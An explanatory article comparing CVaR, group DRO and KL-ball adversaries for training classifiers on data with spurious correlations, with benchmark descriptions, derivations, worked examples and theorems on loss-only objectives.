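# Comparing CVaR, group DRO and KL-ball adversaries for training on biased data

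## What goes wrong when training data contain a spurious correlation?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and adversaries confined to a Kullback–Leibler ball (KL ball) are three ways to train a machine-learning model for a worst case instead of the average case. Researchers use them when an easily learned feature accompanies the right answer in most training examples but not in the rest. Ordinary training can produce a model that relies on that feature, scoring well overall but failing on the examples where the feature is misleading.

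### Averages and groups

The models in question are mostly classifiers: programs that take an input, such as a film review, and output a probability for each possible label, such as "positive" or "negative". A loss function turns each prediction into a number, which is small when the correct label received a high probability. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label then gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

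$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and ℓ is the loss. Every example has the same weight, so a feature that helps on most examples can lower the average loss even if it raises the loss on the others.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a widely used training set written by crowdworkers, words such as "never" and "nobody" appear disproportionately often in contradictions. A model can therefore do well by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, but it will go wrong on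 contradictions that contain no negation. The core feature, which predicts the label everywhere, is whether the meanings of the two sentences conflict.

Researchers divide the data into groups to reveal the failure, usually with one group for each combination of label and spurious feature value, so two labels and two feature values give four groups. The minority groups are those that are rare in training and in which the correlation fails. Worst-group accuracy, which some papers call robust accuracy, is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

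Suppose the correlation holds for 95% of the examples, and a model gets 95% of those right and all the others wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.9025, or about 90%, which doesn't show that the model is always wrong on one group. A model that ignored the spurious feature and got 88% right in every group would have a slightly lower average accuracy. ERM weights the groups the same way during training, so cutting the minority's average loss by 1 lowers the training objective only as much as cutting the majority's by about 0.05.

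Real minority groups are often smaller still. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) lists five benchmark data sets in which the smallest group is 0.37% to 2.06% of the data, so complete failure on that group would lower average accuracy by about two points at most. One of the ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 to recognise hair colour had 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

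Worst-group accuracy also provides a limited guarantee. If the proportions of the groups change between training and use, but the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, accuracy in use is a weighted average of the group accuracies and cannot fall below the lowest of them. The guarantee does not cover a change within a group, or a group that nobody defined.

### Training against a worst case

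Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average over the training data with the largest expected loss over a whole set of distributions. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as a game between two players:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L(\theta, q)$$

Here L(θ, q) is the expected loss of a model with parameters θ on examples drawn from the distribution q, and 𝒬 is the uncertainty set. The adversary chooses q from 𝒬 to maximise the current model's expected loss, and training then updates θ to reduce the loss on that q. A low maximum is desirable because, if 𝒬 contains the distribution the model will encounter in use, the maximum is an upper bound on the expected loss in use.

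Almost everything then depends on the choice of 𝒬. If the set is too small, it may leave out the distribution that matters, and if it is too large, training effort goes into distributions on which no model could do well. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) gives two conditions for a useful set: it covers the test distributions of interest, and some single model has a low loss on every distribution in it.

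Each of the three objectives takes the worst case over a different set of reweightings of the training data. CVaR can put all the weight on any fraction α of the examples, so its value is the average loss over the fraction α with the highest losses. Group DRO can use any mixture of groups defined in advance, so its value is the largest average loss of any group. A KL-ball adversary can use any reweighting whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most a radius κ.

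Of the three methods, only group DRO needs a group label on every training example. Michel and colleagues describe collecting demographic labels as expensive and ethically fraught. Their proposal keeps the KL constraint but uses a trained model as the adversary (a parametric adversary), so the weight on an example depends on its content.

These ideas came from separate fields. CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to choose a portfolio that minimises CVaR while also calculating its value at risk, the loss that the portfolio exceeds only with a given small probability. Divergence balls come from operations research. Ben-Tal and colleagues studied optimisation under uncertain probabilities in a 2013 paper in *Management Science*, and Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally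 Robust Optimization*, showed that the min–max problem over a KL ball can be rewritten as a single convex minimisation. By the time Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) published their review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, researchers in both operations research and statistical learning were using the framework. Work on shifting label proportions and on language modelling had already used the group version when Sagawa and colleagues applied it to neural networks large enough to fit every training example.

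### The test data

Six data sets recur in comparisons of these objectives. Three of them, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, are widely used in the field. *Change is Hard* (2023) includes them in its 12 benchmark data sets, and *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) still uses all three. The other three come into this literature mainly through work on parametric adversaries.

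**BiasedSST** is the simplest of these datasets. Michel and colleagues built it in 2021 from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, by prepending "so ," to some of the sentences, which doesn't change their sentiment. In the training and validation data they added the prefix to 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, so it strongly predicts a negative label. The minority groups are negative reviews without the prefix and positive reviews with it. In the test data they added the prefix to half the reviews in each class so that every group had enough examples, and they computed "average" accuracy by reweighting the groups to their training proportions.

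A classifier that ignored the review and answered "negative" whenever the prefix was present would score 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. This test is harsh and artificial, since few features in ordinary text predict the label so well on their own. In the 2022 follow-up, Michel and colleagues instead describe the prefix as attached to positive reviews. They reprint several of the 2021 results unchanged, including ERM's, so the data are most likely the same and the later wording a mistake. The discrepancy matters little because the construction treats the two labels symmetrically.

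**Waterbirds** applies a similar recipe to images. Sagawa and colleagues combined bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is whether the background shows water or land. **CelebA**, by contrast, is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities that already existed. Here the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of images in each group:

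| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the Waterbirds training images, about 95% of each kind of bird appear against the matching background, while in the validation and test images the split is even. A classifier that used only the background would be right on about 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. A practitioner with only biased data would not have a balanced validation set like this one.

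In CelebA, about 24% of the women in the training images are blond, compared with about 2% of the men. Gender alone therefore never makes "blond" the more likely answer, and a classifier that always answered "dark" would be right 85% of the time. But being male is strong evidence against blond hair, so the errors to worry about are those on blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images. They are just as rare in the test set, where a single photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

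**CivilComments** has no planted feature, but classifiers for this task tend to flag harmless comments because they mention certain demographic groups. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the comment-hosting platform Civil Comments closed in 2017 and released 1.8 million comments. At least ten annotators rated the toxicity of each comment, and about 450,000 comments are also tagged with the identities they mention. The usual version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and use. This version has 269,038 training comments and takes its validation and test comments from different news articles.

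*WILDS* defines 16 groups: toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Comments are grouped by the identities they mention, regardless of who wrote them. Separating toxic from non-toxic comments matters because a classifier could be equally accurate overall for two identities but wrongly flag non-toxic comments about one of them far more often. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 1,045 training examples according to *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022).

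These groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. Group DRO in its usual form needs each example to belong to exactly one group. A common workaround is to train with four groups (toxic or not, Black identity mentioned or not) and test on all 16, so the uncertainty set used in training does not match the groups used in the score. *WILDS* cautions that annotators may disagree more about comments on some identities than on others, in which case part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy reflects noisier labels rather than a spurious correlation.

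Papers that use CivilComments do not always use the same data. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles* uses 148,304 training comments. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) draws a new sample of 200,000 from the original 1.8 million and assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions, which removes the overlap between identity groups but changes which comments they contain. Worst-group accuracies from papers that use different versions are not directly comparable.

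DWMW17 and FDCL18 are collections of tweets. DWMW17 has about 25,000, of which 6% are hate speech, 76% offensive and 18% neither. FDCL18 has about 100,000, of which 5% are hateful, 27% abusive, 54% normal and 14% spam. Dialect is the suspected spurious feature in both, because earlier work found that toxic labels correlate strongly with markers of the English that minority groups speak. That correlation may come partly from the annotators. If so, the test labels share it, and high accuracy on them shows agreement with the annotators but perhaps not fair treatment of the speakers.

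Neither collection records anyone's dialect, so Michel and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the tweets into four varieties (White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other). Combining these with the labels gives 12 groups for DWMW17 and 16 for FDCL18. The classifier's output correlates well with self-reported race but is still a guess about each tweet. Groups with fewer than 100 test examples were too small to measure, so Michel and colleagues merged them into one. A model's worst "group" on these data can therefore be a mixture of several dialects and labels.

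## What worst case does each objective guard against?

Let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the current model's losses on the n training examples. In all three objectives the adversary replaces ERM's equal weights of 1/n with its own, q₁ to qₙ, which cannot be negative and must sum to 1:

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, \ell_i$$

An unconstrained adversary would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss. Each objective prevents this with a different constraint.

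Under all three objectives, the adversary can only reweight examples already in the training set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) makes this point about balls defined by divergences such as KL, and it also holds for CVaR and group DRO on a finite training set. If the Waterbirds training set had no waterbirds on land, no reweighting could add one.

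### CVaR: a cap on each example

Under CVaR, no example may have more than 1/α times its original weight, so qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn). At α = 0.1, an example can count for up to ten times its normal share. The adversary maximizes the loss by giving this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weight runs out. This covers a fraction α of the examples, so the CVaR objective is their average loss.

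The same value also has a solved, or dual, form, which Rockafellar and Uryasev used for portfolios:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \right\}$$

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a threshold on the loss. To see where the formula comes from, take any number η and any weights that respect the cap:

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;=\; \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta) \;\le\; \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta)_+ \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

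The first inequality drops the examples with losses below η, which could only lower the sum, and the second raises every remaining weight to its cap. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the loss the adversary can reach. The bound is exact when a fraction α of the losses lies above η, because the adversary then gives zero weight to everything below η and the full cap to everything above it. As *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) notes, the best η is therefore a quantile of the losses. In finance, this quantile is called value at risk.

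The dual form replaces a maximum over n weights with a minimum over one number, η. It also shows that an example with a loss below η has no influence on the model at that training step.

### Group DRO: only whole groups

The group DRO adversary cannot choose examples individually. In the formulation of Sagawa and colleagues, it picks one share β_g for each group, and every example in that group gets an equal part of it. If L_g is the average loss in group g, then

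$$\max_{\beta} \; \sum_g \beta_g L_g \;=\; \max_g L_g$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst mixture is always a single group, or a tie between several.

Group DRO gives easy examples in the worst group as much extra weight as hard ones. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Group DRO can raise each of these to about 86 times its original weight, but it can raise an image of a landbird on land to at most 1.4 times, since that group already makes up 73% of the data. Group DRO has four candidates for the worst case, one per group, while CVaR with the same 86-fold cap could choose any 56 images, which can be done in more than 10¹³⁰ ways.

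That restriction assumes that the training examples represent their group well, which is doubtful for a group of 56. Jo and colleagues therefore also let each group's distribution shift by a limited Wasserstein distance, with a larger limit for smaller groups. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They measure it between the network's internal representations of the images, so the shifted distribution can contain points that no training image occupies.

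### The KL ball: a budget for the whole reweighting

For weights on n examples, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log (n q_i)$$

The term nqᵢ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies example i's weight, so the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under the adversary's weights. It is zero when every weight stays at 1/n and reaches its maximum, log n, when a single example has all the weight.

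A Lagrangian gives the adversary's best weights within the radius κ. It puts a price τ on each unit of divergence and a second price μ on breaking the rule that the weights sum to 1:

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;-\; \tau\left(\sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) - \kappa\right) \;-\; \mu\left(\sum_i q_i - 1\right)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

$$\ell_i - \tau\left(\log(n q_i) + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

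Solving for qᵢ gives exp(ℓᵢ/τ) times a constant that is the same for every example. The weights must sum to 1, which fixes the constant:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

The remaining unknown, τ, follows from the radius: it is the value at which these weights have a divergence of exactly κ. A small radius means a large τ and nearly equal weights, while a large radius means a small τ and weights that concentrate on the highest losses. Putting the weights back into the objective gives the dual form, the convex minimisation that Hu and Hong described:

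$$\min_{\tau > 0} \left\{ \tau \kappa + \tau \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(\ell_i/\tau) \right) \right\}$$

Outside machine learning, these weights are called a Gibbs distribution or exponential tilting. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) uses them to represent the worst-case beliefs of a decision-maker who is unsure of a prior.

Once κ reaches log n, the adversary can put all the weight on one example, and the objective becomes the largest loss. This can happen at ordinary-looking settings. Michel and colleagues tried radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for their KL baseline. Waterbirds has 4,795 images, so log n is about 8.5, and a radius of 10 would exceed it. The limit is lower when training computes the maximum over a small batch.

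The parametric adversary must stay within the KL budget and also generate its weights with a model that takes the text as input. At the same radius, its worst case can't exceed that of the unrestricted KL adversary, because it can use fewer reweightings. However, the training procedure fixes τ rather than the radius, so the divergence can go above or below the intended limit.

### Four examples

Suppose that a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0 on four training examples. Suppose also that the first and last examples form group A and the middle two form group B. The adversaries then choose these weights:

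| Loss | Group | ERM | Group DRO | CVaR, α = 0.5 | KL, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 3.0 | A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| **Weighted average loss** | | **0.95** | **1.55** | **1.75** | **2.55** |

For CVaR, the cap on each weight is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the two highest losses receive all the weight. With η = 0.5, the dual form also gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75, and any η between 0.2 and 0.5 gives the same value. Setting η = 1 gives 2.0, a valid upper bound but not the lowest one.

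Group DRO puts all its weight on group A, whose average loss is 1.55, compared with 0.35 for group B. The easiest of the four examples gets half the weight because it shares a group with the hardest one. The KL adversary gives every example some weight, but the example with a loss of 3.0 gets about 12 times as much as the one with a loss of 0.5, since exp(3.0 − 0.5) ≈ 12.

CVaR treats those two examples alike. If the highest loss rose from 3 to 30, CVaR's value would change but its weights would not. The KL weights would change, in a way that depends on whether the experimenter had fixed τ or κ. Suppose training reduced all four losses to a tenth. At τ = 1, the weight on the worst example would fall from 0.83 to 0.30, so the adversary would barely reweight the examples. At a fixed radius, τ would also fall to a tenth and the weights would stay the same. The weights in two papers that both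 use "a KL adversary" may therefore differ a good deal late in training, when losses are small.

### The order of the bounds

Let α be the share of the smallest group. For any model, the objectives then fall in a fixed order:

$$\text{worst-group loss} \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \text{KL worst case at } \kappa = \log(1/\alpha)$$

The proof consists of showing that each uncertainty set lies inside the next. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller.

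If a group makes up a share s ≥ α of the data, putting all the weight on it multiplies the weight of each of its examples by 1/s. This is at most 1/α, the CVaR cap, so the CVaR adversary can match the group DRO adversary's choice of any such group.

If the weights respect the CVaR cap, every factor nqᵢ is at most 1/α, so every log(nqᵢ) is at most log(1/α). The KL divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is also at most log(1/α), and the weights lie inside the KL ball. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) writes the CVaR set in a form that makes it easy to see that CVaR limits the largest log-ratio between the new and old weights, whereas the KL ball limits only the average.

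In the four-example case, each group has a share of 0.5, so the matching KL radius is log 2 ≈ 0.69, slightly smaller than the 0.76 that corresponds to τ = 1 in the table. At this radius, the worst-case loss is 1.55 for group DRO, 1.75 for CVaR and about 2.49 for the KL ball. The group DRO and CVaR values would be equal if the two examples with the highest losses formed a group.

This result is useful because it doesn't require knowing the groups. If training brings CVaR at α = 0.05 down to 0.2, then every subset containing at least 5% of the training data has an average loss of at most 0.2. This includes overlapping groups and groups that nobody has thought of. With two labels, a wrong prediction has a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so no such group can have an error rate above 0.2/0.69, or about 29%. These bounds apply only to the training examples and may not hold on new data.

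### Why a valid bound can mislead

A low CVaR guarantees a low worst-group loss, but a high CVaR may have nothing to do with any group. Compare two models on data in which the minority group makes up 10%:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the minority group (10% of the data) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Loss on most of the majority (80%) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss on the rest of the majority (10%) | 0.1 | 2.0 |
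| Worst-group loss | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| KL worst case at κ = log 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Model 2 performs about equally well on both groups, but CVaR and the KL objective both rank it below Model 1 because some majority examples are hard. The bound is exact for Model 1, since the minority group and the worst tenth of the data are the same examples, but it is more than six times too high for Model 2.

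*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) describes the same two extremes for a related objective. The bound is tight when losses vary between groups but not within them. It is loosest when α is small and a group that does well on average has a tail of very high losses, with about as many examples in that tail as in the smallest group. Training then focuses on that tail, although the group as a whole was already well served.

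Counting errors instead of using a smooth loss makes the problem more severe. Each example then has a loss of 0 or 1, so once the overall error rate exceeds α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of errors and CVaR equals 1. The hair-colour network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM was wrong on 5.2% of the test images, and blond men make up 0.9% of those images. With α set to 0.9%, CVaR is 1, which only bounds the worst group's error rate at 100%. CVaR would also be 1 for any network with an error rate above 0.9%, however evenly its errors were spread across the groups.

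### One setting, two very different adversaries

The order of the bounds suggests pairing α = 0.1 with κ = log 10, because an adversary that puts equal weight on a tenth of the data uses a KL budget of exactly log 10. Michel and colleagues use this correspondence to set the limit at log 10 when they screen adversaries during model selection. They call it a heuristic because the adversary need not spread its weight evenly.

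The difference is large when a few examples stand out. Suppose 0.1% of the examples have a high loss and all the others share a lower one. Under CVaR each example can have at most ten times its original weight, so together the 0.1% can have at most 1%. The KL adversary can give them a total weight m, spread the rest evenly over the other examples, and stay within its budget as long as

$$m \log\frac{m}{0.001} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{0.999} \;\le\; \log 10$$

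The largest m that satisfies this is about 0.43. The KL adversary can therefore put 43% of its weight on 0.1% of the examples, raising each to about 430 times its original weight. This stays within the budget because the divergence is an average of log-ratios, and the slightly negative log-ratio on the other 57% of the weight, which stays on ordinary examples, offsets part of the increase from the concentration.

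If the rare examples have a loss of 5 and the rest 0.1, the average loss is 0.105, CVaR is 0.149 and the KL worst case is about 2.2. CVaR gives so small a set little weight in training. With the KL ball, the rare examples account for nearly the whole objective, which helps if they are a neglected group and does harm if they are labelling mistakes. At a fixed radius, they would get 43% of the weight even if the gap in loss were small, because τ shrinks in proportion to the gap.

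By the same arithmetic, protecting a very small group requires a large cap or radius. Covering the 1.2% of Waterbirds images that show waterbirds on land takes a cap of 86 for CVaR and a radius of about 4.5 for the KL ball. Even then, either adversary can put the extra weight on entirely different images.

### Between the cap and the exponential: χ²-DRO

CVaR and the KL ball are the two ends of a family. Duchi and Namkoong study worst cases over balls defined by a range of divergences, with a parameter k that sets how steeply a divergence penalises large weights. For k above 1 and radius ρ, the worst case has a dual form much like that of CVaR:

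$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ c_k(\rho) \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \eta)_+^{k_*} \right)^{1/k_*} + \eta \right\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}$$

The constant c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k−1)ρ)^{1/k} grows with the radius ρ. Differentiating the expression in brackets with respect to each loss gives the adversary's weights, which are proportional to the loss's excess over the threshold, raised to the exponent k_* − 1. As k goes to infinity, this exponent goes to 0 and every example above the threshold gets the same weight, as in CVaR. At k = 2 the exponent is 1, so the weight increases linearly with the excess. As k falls towards 1, the exponent goes to infinity and the weights approach the exponential weights of the KL ball.

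Setting k = 2 gives χ²-DRO, in which the divergence is the mean squared change in the weights, relative to their original size. For the four examples, at the radius that matches α = 0.5, the weights are about 0.07, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.68, and the worst-case loss is 2.14, between CVaR's 1.75 and the KL value of 2.49. When the radius is small enough that no weight falls to zero, the χ² worst case is the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, so it penalises a model whose losses differ across examples.

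Hashimoto and colleagues proposed χ²-DRO for services that lose the users they serve badly and then retrain on those who remain, so a minority can shrink with each round. They prove that the χ² worst case at radius (1/α − 1)² is at least as large as the loss of any group with share α. Zhai and colleagues add that CVaR lies between the group's loss and the χ² worst case. They use the same ball, but their radius is half as large because they define the divergence with a factor of ½. The dual constant in Hashimoto and colleagues' paper is larger than this radius requires, so its bound is valid but looser than necessary.

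The radius is also larger than groups of 10% require. Putting all the weight on a tenth of the data produces a χ² divergence of 1/α − 1 = 9, without the factor of ½, while the formula gives 81. At a radius of 81, the adversary could put about 29% of its weight on the 0.1% of examples in the earlier calculation, compared with about 10% at a radius of 9. A χ² objective "for groups of 10%" may therefore be much closer to the KL ball than to CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong consider it hard to say exactly what size of subpopulation a given radius protects for divergence balls other than CVaR's.

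They also show that training against a stronger adversary can take more data. A model trained on n examples has a somewhat higher worst-case loss than the best model in its class. This excess shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) for k = 2 or above but only as n^(−1/3) for k = 1.5, so halving it at k = 1.5 takes about eight times the data instead of four. They prove that no other method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Stronger adversaries need more data because they depend more on the rarest and highest losses, which take many examples to estimate. These results don't cover the KL ball, which corresponds to k = 1.

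They also give an example in which a worst case over examples has the same solution as a worst case over groups. The data come from several populations that differ only in their means, and the model is a single number or vector that should be close to all the data. If 90% of the points lie around 0 and 10% around 10, ordinary averaging gives an estimate of 1. As α approaches zero, the CVaR estimate approaches 5, the point equally far from both populations, which group DRO would choose if it had the group labels. This result depends on the noise being the same in every population, which ensures that the points with the highest losses always come from the populations that the estimate serves worst.

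### Between examples and groups: topic CVaR

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) combines the CVaR cap with the groups of group DRO. The goal was a language model that does well on restaurant reviews even when most of its training text is news. When applied to single sentences, CVaR put too much weight on odd and ungrammatical ones that no realistic test set would consist of. The paper therefore uses a topic model to sort the sentences into ten topics and applies the cap to whole topics, so a topic's weight can be at most 1/α times its share of the training data.

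Suppose three topics have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and average losses of 1, 2 and 4. At α = 0.4, topic CVaR caps the last topic's weight at half, so the adversary puts the other half on the second topic, for a worst-case loss of 3. ERM's average loss would be 1.9, and group DRO's worst case would be 4 because it can put all the weight on the last topic. Once α is no larger than the smallest topic's share, the cap no longer limits any topic's weight, and topic CVaR becomes group DRO with topics as groups. If every sentence were its own topic, topic CVaR would be ordinary CVaR.

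Oren and colleagues also subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that topic, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. The adversary then chooses the topic with the most room for improvement. With raw losses, it would keep choosing news, because news is harder to predict than reviews and even an excellent model has a higher loss on it. Group DRO has the same weakness whenever one group's labels are noisier than another's, because the noisy group can still have the highest loss after the model has learned all it can from it.

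Grouping by topic and adjusting the loss both mattered in tests on 2019 language models. The metric was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. On new reviews, a model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, and one trained in the ordinary way on 10% reviews and 90% news had 43. Topic CVaR lowered the 43 by 5.5 points. Without the topics, perplexity rose above 80 at α = 0.2, and without the adjusted loss, the model concentrated almost entirely on news.

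## Can an objective that sees only losses find the minority group?

Topic CVaR and group DRO both need the examples sorted into topics or groups before training starts. Plain CVaR and the unrestricted KL adversary use only the losses, so neither objective would change if the same losses fell on different examples, whatever the value of α or κ.

Suppose one model has a loss of 3.1 on a minority group that makes up 5% of the data and 0.1 on everything else. Another has a loss of 3.1 on a random 5% of every group and 0.1 on the rest. CVaR and the KL objective give these two models the same score. Group DRO gives the first 3.1 and the second 0.25, because it averages within each group before it takes the maximum.

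CVaR and the KL ball are therefore loss-only objectives, as is ERM's plain average. The mathematical term is "law invariant", which *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) applies to any risk measure that gives the same value to any two random quantities with the same distribution.

Loss-only objectives that rise with the losses have a second property. If each model's losses are sorted from lowest to highest and the first model's loss is no higher than the second's at any rank, such an objective cannot favour the second model. Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance, and *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) notes that, for a broad class of risk measures, respecting it is equivalent to being law invariant.

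### A minority of 5%

The numbers in this example are invented. A data set has two minority groups, each with 2.5% of the examples. A shortcut model relies on the spurious feature and has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 3.1 on both minority groups. A second model relies on the core feature. In case A, the core feature gives a weak but reliable signal, so the second model's loss is 0.4 on every example. In case B, the signal is usually clear but sometimes misleading, so the second model's loss is 3.1 on a random 10% of every group and 0.1 elsewhere.

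| Objective | Shortcut model | Core model, case A | Core model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.40 | 3.10 |
| KL ball, κ = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Group DRO | 3.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In case A, ERM picks the shortcut and the other objectives pick the core model. The shortcut's CVaR is 0.1 + 0.15/α for α of at least 0.05 and 3.1 for smaller α, so it exceeds the core model's 0.4 whenever α is below 0.5. The KL adversary must raise the minority's weight from 5% to 10% to bring the shortcut's loss up to 0.4, which requires a divergence of 0.1 log 2 + 0.9 log(0.9/0.95), or about 0.021. With any larger radius, the KL objective picks the core model.

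In case B, no CVaR level α or KL radius κ favours the core model. A tenth of its losses are at 3.1, compared with a twentieth of the shortcut's, so when each model's losses are sorted, the shortcut's are never higher at any rank. At best the core model ties, when α is at most 0.05 or κ is at least log 20 (about 3.0), because both worst cases are then 3.1. Group DRO still picks the core model, whose worst-group loss is 0.4 against the shortcut's 3.1, because it uses group labels, and the losses alone don't contain that information.

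Dominance also arises in linear regression. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the inputs and target are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, ordinary least squares has the lowest losses in this rank-by-rank sense. It therefore minimises the worst case over every ball they study. If one of the inputs were a spurious feature, the robust model would rely on it exactly as much as the least-squares model does.

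### Theorems about counting errors

The best-known results are for the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied balls defined by f-divergences, the family that includes KL and χ². They proved that the worst-case error rate over such a ball ranks models in the same order as the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst case stays below 1. Once it reaches 1 for one model, it is also 1 for every model with at least as many errors. The theorem applies to any type of model and holds on a finite training set.

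With the 0–1 loss, the error rate determines the whole distribution of losses, so a loss-only objective can depend only on the error rate. At κ = 0.1, an error rate of 5% always gives a worst-case error rate of about 17%, and 10% gives about 26%.

Zhai and colleagues proved the corresponding result for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021). CVaR is the error rate divided by α for error rates up to α, and 1 for higher error rates. A model with the fewest errors therefore also has the lowest possible CVaR. The reverse need not hold, since all models with error rates above α have the same CVaR.

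*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends both results to many other objectives, including quantiles of the loss. The problem can also occur when losses take values other than 0 and 1. According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), CVaR equals the average loss divided by α whenever the losses are non-negative and at least a fraction 1 − α of them are zero. Among models that all meet this condition, minimizing CVaR therefore gives the same model as ERM.

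These theorems explain the two cases. With two labels, a loss of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.67, so the core model in case A makes no errors, while the shortcut is wrong on 5% of the examples. ERM chose the shortcut only because it was more confident on the majority, and counting errors instead would have selected the core model. In case B, the core model is wrong on 10% of the examples, so counting errors would select the shortcut.

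### Theorems about smooth losses

Neural network training uses a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, called a surrogate loss, because the gradient of the 0–1 loss is zero almost everywhere. A surrogate such as the negative log-probability also gives the adversary more information, since a confident mistake has a higher loss than a narrow one.

Hu and colleagues prove a second theorem for this situation under much stronger conditions. The learner must know the true training distribution and be able to choose any measurable function. The loss must belong to a class that includes the usual losses, and the function that defines the divergence must be differentiable, which rules out CVaR. Wherever the worst-case distribution puts weight, the robust solution then makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most likely label under the training distribution. At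 least one robust solution matches the Bayes classifier everywhere.

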